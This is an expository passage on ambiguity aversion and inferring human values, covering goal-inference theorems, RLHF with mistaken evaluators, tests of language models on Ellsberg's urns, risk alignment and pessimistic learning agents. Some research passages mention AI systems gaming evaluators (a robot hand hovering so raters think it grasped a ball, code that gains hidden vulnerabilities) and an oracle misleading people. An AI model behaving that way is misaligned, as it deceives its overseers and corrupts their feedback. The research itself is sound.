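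Even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every situation, every goal is compatible with the agent's behaviour. A planner is a rule that turns a goal into actions. One possible planner ignores the goal and always does what the agent does, so pairing it with any goal produces exactly her behaviour.

Ann, who prefers a bet on an urn with 49 winning balls in 100 to a bet on either colour from Urn I, shows how the disagreement about ambiguity aversion fits this scheme. Here are some of the pairs that explain her choices:

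| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | Money, and to know her odds |
| Follows the maxmin rule | Money |
| Avoids unknown odds out of habit | Money |
| Follows the maxmin rule, but for the opposite of her own goal | To lose money |
| Makes these choices whatever she wants | Anything at all |

The top three rows correspond to serious views about ambiguity aversion. Nobody would believe the bottom two, but Ann's behaviour doesn't rule them out.

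A system that guesses her goal wrongly can fall far short of the best result. Suppose results range from 0 to 100 on some goal, and the system's action scores 70. The action falls 30 points short of the best result for that goal and 70 points short of the best for the opposite goal. If either goal could be hers, no action can guarantee a shortfall of less than 50. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of this kind to show that, whatever the system does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible for some goal compatible with her behaviour.

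Inverse reinforcement learning already had a milder version of this problem. Even if a person always acts perfectly, many goals can explain what she does in one environment. Observing such a person in enough different environments would settle her goal, apart from differences of scale that don't affect her choices. More observation doesn't help when we don't know how well a person plans, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has already seen all of her behavior.

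### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not lead us to "Ann wants money and dislikes unknown odds". They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

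Applying the planner to the goal in a compatible pair produces the behaviour and takes only a few extra lines of code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behaviour, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, Ann might want nothing and act as she does anyway. Or, in every situation, she might want to do exactly what she does, which would make her perfectly rational by definition.

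A sensible account of a person is probably more complex, because it has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Explaining what those people really wanted would require knowing how much of each price was bias, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, but they prove that absurd pairs are simple. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation was short.

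Their argument about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take the most sensible account of Ann, reverse her goal, and also make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it is given, her behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Choosing the simplest account therefore isn't enough to tell us even whether she wants to win money or lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that penalise slow programs, but these didn't solve the problem either.

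In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house that only four tens can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants his money, she has probably considered the cards and concluded that four tens are unlikely. But perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that he does have them. Her call fits both explanations because her goal and her belief about who will win are both reversed.

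If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the variable names were accurate. The parts of a human brain have no such labels. Watching what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards would probably also settle the matter in practice, but only for an observer who already assumed that people usually act sensibly when they know the facts.

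People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which they didn't get from observation alone. Such assumptions can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%. We can fairly safely assume that drivers want to reach their destination and know roughly how. We have no equally uncontroversial assumption for Ann's choices, because people disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

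### An oracle that improves beliefs

Armstrong gives a less formal reason for pessimism in *Oracle AI*, a short post about systems that only answer questions. Such a system might mislead people to achieve its own ends. If designers could define the difference between human beliefs and human values, they could require the system to make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while hardly changing their values. Because such a definition would remove part of the danger, Armstrong suspects, half in jest, that the difference must be hard to define.

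This isn't much of an argument by itself, since a useful distinction can also be an easy one. A reader proposed simply defining beliefs as the contents of a person's map and values as what she wants the territory to be like. That works for Ruth and Carla but not for someone who wants to know what is in Urn I for its own sake, because she values the state of her own map. Telling her how many balls are red would improve her beliefs and also satisfy one of her values. An oracle that had to improve her beliefs without affecting how well her values were satisfied couldn't tell her how many were red.

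### Feedback from people who misjudge what they see

AI developers get much of their evidence about human values from ratings rather than bets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's outputs, and training makes the outputs they like more common. Their judgements depend on what they think the system did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball.

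Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret such feedback using a model of what the evaluator believed. If she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she wants the ball grasped. In their theory, an evaluator looks for certain features, and her rating is the sum

Σ (strength of the feature, as she perceives it) · (its value to her).

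A system with an accurate model of how she perceives each example can work out the values from her ratings. It can then score a new output by its actual features.

In one of their examples, she evaluates computer code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. One program has a vulnerability that she misses. If she never notices any vulnerabilities, her ratings are compatible with hating them, not caring about them or even liking them, so a system could learn to add them. Showing her one more program whose vulnerability she does notice is enough to resolve this. Suppose she rates that program −3 and the one whose vulnerability she missed 2. If she thinks both are valid and notices nothing else relevant apart from the one vulnerability, validity must be worth 2 to her and a vulnerability −5. A system that knows what she overlooked can infer that the true value of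 the program she rated 2 is also −3.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that a person's values can be determined when the combinations of features she perceives are varied enough to account for every combination that can really occur. She can make many mistakes, as long as she sometimes recognises each kind of problem and the system has correct information about when she does.

This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Lang and Forré assume most of what the theorem shows can't be inferred from choices. The system must already know which features the evaluator cares about, how she perceives them and how she combines them, and it learns only how much she values each one. Lang and Forré also point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" could always fit her ratings, but the designer would already have to know her values to specify how much goodness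 each output contained.

They therefore look for a less exact model that can still represent everything the true one can. They suggest using the internal representations of a large language model as the features. They also suggest imitating what people miss, either by asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call these ideas the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested them. Other researchers have tried to infer beliefs instead of assuming them. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Gong and Zhang (2020) proposed a way to infer both a person's goals and her mistaken beliefs about how her environment works.

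### How much a wrong model of people matters

No model of human error is perfect, so it matters how much a small flaw in the model can distort what a system learns. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goal. They chose these biases to do as much damage as possible, and people's actual biases may be less harmful. They also identify conditions under which the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

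A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that this assumption led to very poor inferences when people were irrational in some other way, such as looking only a few steps ahead. In many cases, though, a system did much better if it assumed the right kind of irrationality, even if it got the degree wrong. If that holds for ambiguity, a system that treats Ann's aversion as a steady attitude of uncertain strength should understand her better than one that treats it as random error, though it would still need to know what kind of attitude it was.

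A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a woman orders fish because the café has run out of vegetarian dishes, a system that treats a vegetarian dish as available will infer that she prefers fish. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, the system mistakes a person's best available option for the worst possible one and learns the opposite of what the person wants. Similarly, someone who seems to refuse a bet on Urn I for either colour may not have realised that she could choose the colour.

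A person's errors may also shrink over the time a system observes her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that some methods succeed under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the cost of error

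Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. To accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. His example was that we would demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

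If wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs B, a scientist who minimises the expected cost should accept it only when its probability is above

A / (A + B).

If passing a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, an inspector should pass a drug only if she is at least 99.9% confident that it is safe. If passing defective buckles is only four times as bad as discarding good ones, the threshold is 80%. She may therefore be more confident that a drug she rejects is safe than that the buckles she accepts are sound. An observer can't tell from her choices how confident she is without knowing how bad she thinks each kind of error is.

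Richard Jeffrey, who later developed the theory in which propositions have values, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. He gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might be for children or for pet monkeys. Someone could be confident enough in its safety to give it to the monkeys but not to the children. Whether to accept the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe would therefore depend on its use, but people could rely on the same reported probability in both cases.

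Rudner had anticipated this answer. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that having a credence means accepting a further hypothesis about it. His reply seems right for an individual who is 90% confident. It is less convincing when a scientist has to choose a model, discard some data and publish a figure, because each of those steps is a decision that could turn out badly.

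Jeffrey's division of labour is harder when evidence is thin, because a scientist who reports a range of probabilities has to decide where the range ends. If she knows that a government will plan for the worst case in her range, she may leave out a doubtful estimate because acting on it would cost billions, or include it because people might die if it were ignored. If she includes it, her report could look like pure belief while already containing some caution, and a government that applied the maxmin rule to it would add more.

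### Looking beyond the choices

Jeffrey's advice suggests an obvious remedy, which is to ask people what they believe as well as watching what they choose. If Carla says that her credence in a flood is 20%, a system can work out that money would be worth less to her afterwards. Paying her for an accurate answer may not make it more reliable, however. Suppose that it pays her according to the Brier score, which normally rewards honesty. Carla cares less about money after a flood, so she does best to state the credence c that minimises

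0.2 · (4/9) · (1 − c)² + 0.8 · c².

The answer is 10%, the same as Ruth's. A proper scoring rule works only if the reward is worth the same to her in every state, which brings back the original problem. Asking her avoids this, but it depends on her being honest and knowing what she thinks. Her answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them unless the observer assumes that people generally mean what they say.

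Changing the stakes can help separate beliefs from an aversion to large losses. A homeowner who pays 15 cents per dollar to insure her whole house, but only 10 cents per dollar for a trivial amount of cover, probably has a credence of about 10% in losing the house and a fear of ruin. This assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not she loses the house. Changing the stakes also wouldn't distinguish Ruth from Carla if both responded to larger stakes in the same way, because they would make the same choices at any stakes.

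New evidence doesn't necessarily distinguish them either. Suppose both learn that the spring was unusually wet, which is twice as likely in a year with a flood as in one without. Ruth's credence rises to 18% and Carla's to 33%, but each will now pay up to 18 cents for a dollar of cover. To distinguish them, someone has to give them a probability of a flood that both accept. If both accept 20%, Ruth will pay 20 cents and Carla will still pay 10.

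Sir Percy and Hugo are easier to tell apart. If both learn that Urn I holds between 40 and 60 red balls, Sir Percy still values either colour at 0.4, because he already believed this. Hugo's value rises to 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.48. If they were then offered an urn with exactly 45 winning balls, Sir Percy would take it and Hugo would prefer Urn I. The experiments in which people learned what different colours paid before choosing between hidden lotteries used a similar idea, because the researchers controlled what each participant had seen. All such tests assume that the information changes people's beliefs but not their attitude to ambiguity.

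Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result of this kind about biased learners. A user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time will then seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options have those higher rates, so the observer cannot detect the bias, however many choices they see, unless they know something about the true rates.

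Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily the more they already trust an option. An observer can detect this by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon it, while a sufficiently confident user with the bias will carry on. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the user believes. It also raises an ethical problem, because the system has to sabotage the user's results to find out how she thinks, and the mathematics includes this only as a penalty for each intervention.

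An AI that knows how people go wrong can also be dangerous. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) summarises a paper he wrote with Rebecca Gorman. They warn that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. But a system that correctly identifies the irrationalities can exploit them without giving people anything they value. Armstrong and Gorman conclude from a model of a recommendation system that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn the values directly. One model is limited support for such a general claim. It is also hard to see how a system could learn values from behaviour without learning something about errors, so their advice favours sources in which people state what they want.

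Designers have to add assumptions to whatever evidence a system uses, but they can at least write them down. For a bet on coloured balls, they might assume that a dollar is worth the same whichever colour comes up, which few people would dispute. They should be more hesitant to assume this about a woman whose husband is ill. For Ann, they would have to say whether the system treats her aversion to Urn I as an error, and what she could say or do to change that. She could object to a written assumption, but she is unlikely to discover one that is only implicit in how a program fits her choices.

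## What attitude to ambiguity an AI system should have

An AI system that acts for people will often have too little information to determine the probabilities of the outcomes. Its choices will then reflect some attitude to ambiguity, even if no designer chose one. Language models already show such an attitude when offered Ellsberg's bets.

### What language models choose

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the two-urn problem to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red, then an urn for a $20 bet on black. The researchers asked each model 100 times, with a setting that lets its answers vary. All 400 pairs of answers showed ambiguity aversion.

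People are much less uniform (71% were ambiguity averse in the large online study). None of the four models committed the gambler's fallacy in the same number of trials, so they weren't simply bad at probability. Across all the questions, larger and newer models tended to be more accurate about probabilities but more like people in their preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains the second trend, though they didn't test this. If they are right, developers may be copying their raters' attitude to ambiguity without deciding to.

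Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested smaller open-weight models: Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and two versions of Olmo3-7B. A typical question offered $30 for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn of 50 with an unknown mixture. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models showed "near-ceiling ambiguity aversion", far more than people usually show. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly chose according to the order of the options, which made it look neutral.

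The smaller Qwen3 model still strongly preferred the known urn when it reasoned step by step before answering, even though it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value when the odds were known. Tak and colleagues made the model less averse to ambiguity by altering its internal activations to represent sadness, and sad people also become less averse in some experiments. But prompting the model to act sad made it slightly more averse.

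A third experiment used more varied bets. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet menus of two to four gambles from a pool of 30, with prizes of up to $3 and three degrees of ambiguity. He estimated how reliably each model chose the gamble with the highest expected utility, assuming that it picks gamble r with a probability proportional to

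exp(α · EU(r)).

At α = 0 the model chooses at random, and at large α it almost always picks the best gamble. For GPT-4o, the estimate of α fell from about 110 to 52 as Helzner raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. If two gambles differ by 0.02 in expected utility, these estimates imply that GPT-4o chooses the better one 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest. He found no clear trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there might be one that his data didn't show.

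A high α doesn't show that a model is neutral about ambiguity. Helzner had to estimate the models' beliefs from the same choices used to estimate α, so a model that avoids unknown urns can look like a reliable maximiser with pessimistic beliefs about them. He says that the design can't test for ambiguity aversion.

### An attitude or a memorised answer

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and articles, usually alongside the finding that people choose the urn whose contents are known. A model trained on that text could repeat the usual answer without having any general attitude to missing information. The unanimity in Bini and colleagues' results would fit either this explanation or a strong general attitude.

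A model could also choose the known urn in these questions without being averse to ambiguity. Someone with a credence of one half in each colour is indifferent between the urns, and Bini and colleagues' prompt allowed only two answers, with the known urn always listed first. A model that maximises expected utility and breaks ties by taking the first option would give the answers they recorded. Tak and colleagues varied the order, which rules out that explanation for most of their models, but a model could still break ties in favour of known odds. Their sample question is also only about red, so a model that expected fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn to be red would make the same choice.

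Researchers could use Ellsberg's own variation, in which only 49 of the known urn's 100 balls win. A model that still prefers that urn gives up some chance of winning, and researchers could keep lowering the number until it switches. They could also test unlikely gains and losses, where people's behaviour changes. A model that had only memorised the textbook answer might choose known odds everywhere, while one that had learned human attitudes in more detail might seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely.

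Tasks that don't resemble urns would be better still. A programming assistant, for example, could choose between a software library that fails in 5% of cases and one with almost no track record. If its choices there are unrelated to its answers about urns, those answers are weak evidence of how it will act. But a memorised answer may still be harmful, since a model that has learned to associate known odds with good sense might apply the association wherever a problem looks similar.

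Bini and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the two models Helzner tested also date from that year. Tak and colleagues' urn test used small models, some of them newer. None of the three experiments includes a leading model released in 2026, so they can't establish how current systems choose.

### Copy, correct or ask

Developers can try to change whatever attitude a model picks up in training. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two ways of deciding what that attitude should be. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" is a means to good results, and its developer sets or limits that attitude.

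Their example is a choice of restaurant. Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable one doesn't take bookings, and both put the chance of getting a table at 50%. Nate tries the fashionable one, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, and one of them would be unhappy with it.

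Clatterbuck and colleagues class ambiguity aversion as a kind of risk aversion but concentrate on another kind, the wish to avoid the worst outcomes. To turn their example into one about ambiguity, suppose Kate can say only that the chance of a table is between 30% and 90%. Let dinner at the fashionable restaurant be worth 1, dinner at the other 0.5, and no dinner 0. If she considers every chance in the range equally likely, trying her luck is worth 0.6 on average, yet she books. What her assistant should do depends on why she books and on what it knows:

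| Why Kate avoids unknown odds | The assistant has records showing a 60% chance | The assistant knows only the range |
|---|---|---|
| She is making a mistake | Try the fashionable restaurant | Try the fashionable restaurant |
| She guards against the worst case when evidence is thin | Try the fashionable restaurant | Book the other |
| She values having had a good chance | Try the fashionable restaurant | Try the fashionable restaurant |
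| She dislikes not knowing her odds | Tell her the figure, then try the fashionable restaurant | Book the other if her dislike costs her more than 0.1 |

The third row may be surprising, since Bradley's theory explains why people avoid ambiguous urns. In that theory, such a person values a chance x of a good at x times the value of the good or more, because she would rather lose after having a good chance than after having none. So trying her luck is worth at least 0.6 to Kate, while the other restaurant is worth only 0.5. Her taste for good chances can make her prefer a known chance to an unknown one, but it can't make her prefer a certainty worth 0.5 to either.

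The instruction "copy the user" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether to copy Kate's choice or her rule. An assistant that copies her choice always makes the booking, while one that applies her rule to its own evidence does so only when it knows no more than she does. Applying her rule seems better if she is only being cautious about thin evidence.

A developer who thinks Kate is making a mistake could try to build an assistant that doesn't make it, but instructions alone may not be enough. When Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think like rational investors who use expected utility, the share of answers that fitted the theory rose by only about four percentage points across six questions about preferences. Adding a summary of known human biases made the answers fit worse, though the researchers tried this only on questions about risk. Another problem is that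 philosophers still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake, so a developer who corrects it is settling the dispute for every user.

The developer also has its own stake in how cautious the system is. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a reckless system can expose its developer to legal and moral liability and damage the developer's reputation. This gives the developer reason to make the system avoid anything unproven, which can conflict with the interests of a user who would gladly take the chance.

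The assistant could instead ask, and it may not need to ask much. Suppose Kate gives a weight a to the worst case and the rest to the best. Trying her luck is then worth

0.3a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 − 0.6a,

which is less than 0.5 only if a is above two thirds. The assistant doesn't need to measure her pessimism exactly, only to find out which side of two thirds it falls on. For a choice between options worth 0.5 and between 0.6 and 0.9, it needn't ask at all.

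But the way the assistant asks can change Kate's answer, since people's ambiguity aversion depends on comparisons and wording. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. Asking about Kate's reasons would probably be more informative. For example, the assistant could ask whether she would still book if the restaurant's records showed a 60% chance but she never saw them. It could also phone the restaurant, since the chance may be easier to find out than her attitude.

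A more radical proposal is to align AI systems with standards appropriate to their roles instead of with preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and say that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. They deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, so they wouldn't correct Kate just for departing from it. They also wouldn't have an assistant simply match her preferences, which may change or conflict from one setting to another. On this approach, a system that manages pensions could be more cautious than one that suggests restaurants, even for the same person. But someone still has to decide how much caution each role requires, and people who disagree about Ellsberg's urns may disagree about that too.

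### One system, many users

Copying each user's caution can also produce a result that nobody wants. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem for artificial agents making risky choices. In her example, a rescue centre run by an artificial agent can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose the first, and a person deciding once could defend that.

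But suppose such centres face this choice 100 times, and the rescues succeed or fail independently. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 probability of saving fewer than 100. Even a cautious official considering all 100 cases together would want the centres to take the chance. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, because what an artificial agent should choose depends on whether it stands in for the people involved in each choice or for those who design and regulate all such agents.

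Ambiguity creates a similar problem. Suppose an assistant places one bet for each of 1,000 people like Ann, who would rather bet on an urn with 49 winning balls in 100 than on either colour from Urn I. If it copies them all, about 490 of them will win. If it instead draws from Urn I, with replacement, and bets on red for half of them and on black for the other half, the expected number of winners is

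500r + 500(1 − r) = 500,

where r is the share of red balls. The uncertainty about r cancels out for the group. If the assistant also uses a lottery to decide who gets which colour, each person has an even chance as well, for the same reason that Raiffa's coin gives one person an even chance.

Risks shrink as a share of the total when many independent cases are added up, but ambiguity may not. If an AI assistant moves 1,000 people's savings into the same untested fund, one unknown fact about the fund affects them all, and adding more people doesn't make the average result more predictable. A company with millions of users can therefore have a good reason to be more cautious than each user would be alone. To decide whether a system with many users should be bolder or more cautious, its designers need to know whether the unknowns differ from user to user and whether the system can balance one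 bet against another.

### What caution costs

Suppose a system waters a greenhouse. The familiar schedule produces a crop worth 0.5 a week. A new schedule would also produce a crop worth a fixed amount each week, but all anyone knows is that the amount is between 0.3 and 0.9.

| How the system evaluates a schedule | Familiar | New | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the average, with every value equally likely | 0.5 | 0.6 | New |
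| By the worst case | 0.5 | 0.3 | Familiar |
| By the best case | 0.5 | 0.9 | New |

For a single week, worst-case evaluation costs 0.1 on average. It costs much more over 100 weeks if one week's trial reveals what the new schedule is worth:

| Plan | Total if the new schedule is worth 0.3 | Total if it is worth 0.9 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the familiar schedule | 50 | 50 | 50 |
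| Try the new schedule once, then use the better one | 49.8 | 90 | 63.3 |

A system that follows the maxmin rule still refuses to try the new schedule, because its worst total would be 49.8 instead of 50. It gives up a possible gain of 40 to avoid losing 0.2. It also never collects the evidence that would show it was wrong.

Best-case evaluation works better here because it corrects itself. The optimistic system tries the new schedule as if it were worth 0.9, and if it turns out to be worth 0.3, it goes back a week later. Many learning programs rely on this. In a method that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, a program scores each action by

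average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of trials and n is the number of times it has tried that action. After 100 trials, an action with an average reward of 0.5 from 90 trials scores about 0.82, while one with an average of 0.4 from ten trials scores about 1.36. The program picks the second action because it knows less about it. As it tries that action more often, the bonus shrinks and the average counts for more.

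Such a program chooses ambiguous options in order to learn, and it doesn't need a preference for ambiguity itself. A Bayesian that plans all 100 weeks in advance would also try the new schedule, as the average totals show. Someone who bets only once on Ellsberg's urn has no later choices that learning could improve, so the success of optimistic programs doesn't make the usual urn choices a mistake.

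Optimism is dangerous when the system can't recover from a bad trial. Suppose that if the new schedule is worth less than 0.5, its first week also kills the plants. If every value from 0.3 to 0.9 is equally likely, the plants would die with probability one third. Trying the new schedule then has an average total of 46.8, so the averaging system refuses to try it, without needing a special attitude to ambiguity. The optimistic system still tries it. However, the averaging system is safe only if it has considered that the plants could die and given that possibility enough weight.

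Caution also depends on the starting point if designers measure results as changes from current practice. If the greenhouse now uses the familiar schedule, switching to the new one changes the weekly value by between −0.2 and +0.4. The worst change is a loss, so a system that judges options by their worst possible change keeps the familiar schedule. But if a previous operator has just installed the new schedule, and nobody has measured its results, switching back changes the value by between −0.4 and +0.2. The same system now keeps the new schedule, even though the schedules and the evidence are the same in both cases.

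The ordinary maxmin rule compares total values, so it chooses the familiar schedule in both cases. But it doesn't always favour doing nothing. If a patient's prospects without treatment are somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and a well-tested treatment gives 0.5, the rule recommends treatment. Making a system ambiguity averse therefore won't always make it interfere as little as possible.

### Learning from records alone

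Some systems have to learn from a fixed set of records, without trying anything themselves, as when a hospital uses old files to improve its treatments. If such a system is too optimistic about an option, it can't discover the mistake, because it runs no new trials.

Suppose the records cover a familiar treatment that works half the time and nine rare ones that work 40% of the time. The hospital has used the familiar treatment on 1,000 patients and each rare one on two. The probability that at least one rare treatment worked both times is

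1 − (1 − 0.4²)⁹ ≈ 0.79.

A program that picks the treatment with the highest recorded success rate will therefore usually recommend an inferior one and predict that it will work every time. As the number of rarely used treatments grows, so does the chance that one of them looks perfect by luck. Designers can prevent this by subtracting a penalty from each success rate that is larger for treatments with fewer records. A treatment that worked for both of its two patients then scores below one that worked for 500 out of 1,000.

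In 2021 Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that this kind of pessimism can work well even if the records contain little information about most courses of action, as long as they cover the best one adequately. But in the same year Chenjun Xiao and colleagues showed that in simple one-step problems, optimistic and neutral rules can match pessimistic ones on the usual worst-case measure of performance. They found a justification for pessimism only under a different measure, which accounts for how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action from the records.

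A Bayesian can also avoid the hospital's error. If she knows that treatments of this kind rarely work much more than half the time, two successes will barely raise her estimate of a new one. Pessimism is useful to a designer who lacks reliable knowledge like this, but the reason for it is closer to caution about thin evidence than to a dislike of ambiguity.

### When no hypothesis is complete

An ordinary Bayesian learner needs a list of complete hypotheses about its environment, and the usual guarantees require the true hypothesis to be on the list. This requirement is hard to meet in the real world, which is much more complicated than anything the learner can represent. In 2020 the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a theory of learning for such cases, called infra-Bayesianism. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one might specify that plants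 wilt when the soil is too dry but place no constraint on the weather. Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of probability functions, to which the agent applies the maxmin rule.

The agent can benefit without learning everything about the weather. If the incomplete hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it safely, it should eventually do about as well as the hypothesis guarantees, whatever the weather does. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy derived limits on how much such an agent loses while learning, even when an adversary picks from the permitted probabilities.

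Infra-Bayesianism also has an answer to the conflict between an agent's plans and its later choices. When the agent learns that something hasn't happened, it keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if it had. Take Siniscalchi's example again, in which a yellow ball pays $100 in any case and the agent bets on red or black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. With b as the original chance of black, 2/3 − b as that of yellow, and the utility of $100 set at 1, it calculates

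black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3,

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3.

The agent bets on black, as it would have planned to do before the news, so it has no reason to pay to avoid the news. But if yellow had paid nothing, black would be worth b, which could be 0, and red would be worth 1/3, so the agent would bet on red. Its choice between red and black depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow. The theory avoids the money pump by giving up the principle that only the remaining possibilities matter, and someone who finds that principle compelling will think this is too much to give up.

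### Pessimism with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter combined pessimism with asking for help in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent assigns a credence to each of many models of the world. It selects models in order, from most to least credible, until their combined credence reaches a level the designer sets. It then evaluates each plan by the worst result any of the selected models predicts.

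Suppose the greenhouse system has four models of the new schedule:

| Model | Credence | Predicted value of the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 |

If the designer sets the level at 0.8, the system considers only models A and B. Their worst prediction is 0.6, so the system tries the new schedule. At a level of 0.9, it also considers model C, which predicts that the plants will die, so it keeps the familiar schedule. The designer's choice of level determines how unlikely a disaster must be for the system to ignore it.

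On its own, such an agent would learn little, because it would avoid anything unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand control to a mentor, either a person or an existing system known to be safe, and learn from what the mentor does. They proved that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, while the probability that it hands over control falls towards zero. They also proved that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, so designers don't have to list the disasters they are worried about.

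The proofs assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, an assumption infra-Bayesianism tries to weaken. The agent also needs far more computing power than any real system has. The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, so it can rule out new kinds of success as well as new kinds of disaster. It doesn't protect against harmful things the mentor has already done. If the mentor has flooded the greenhouse before, the guarantee doesn't cover another flood, and the agent has to learn from its rewards that flooding is bad.
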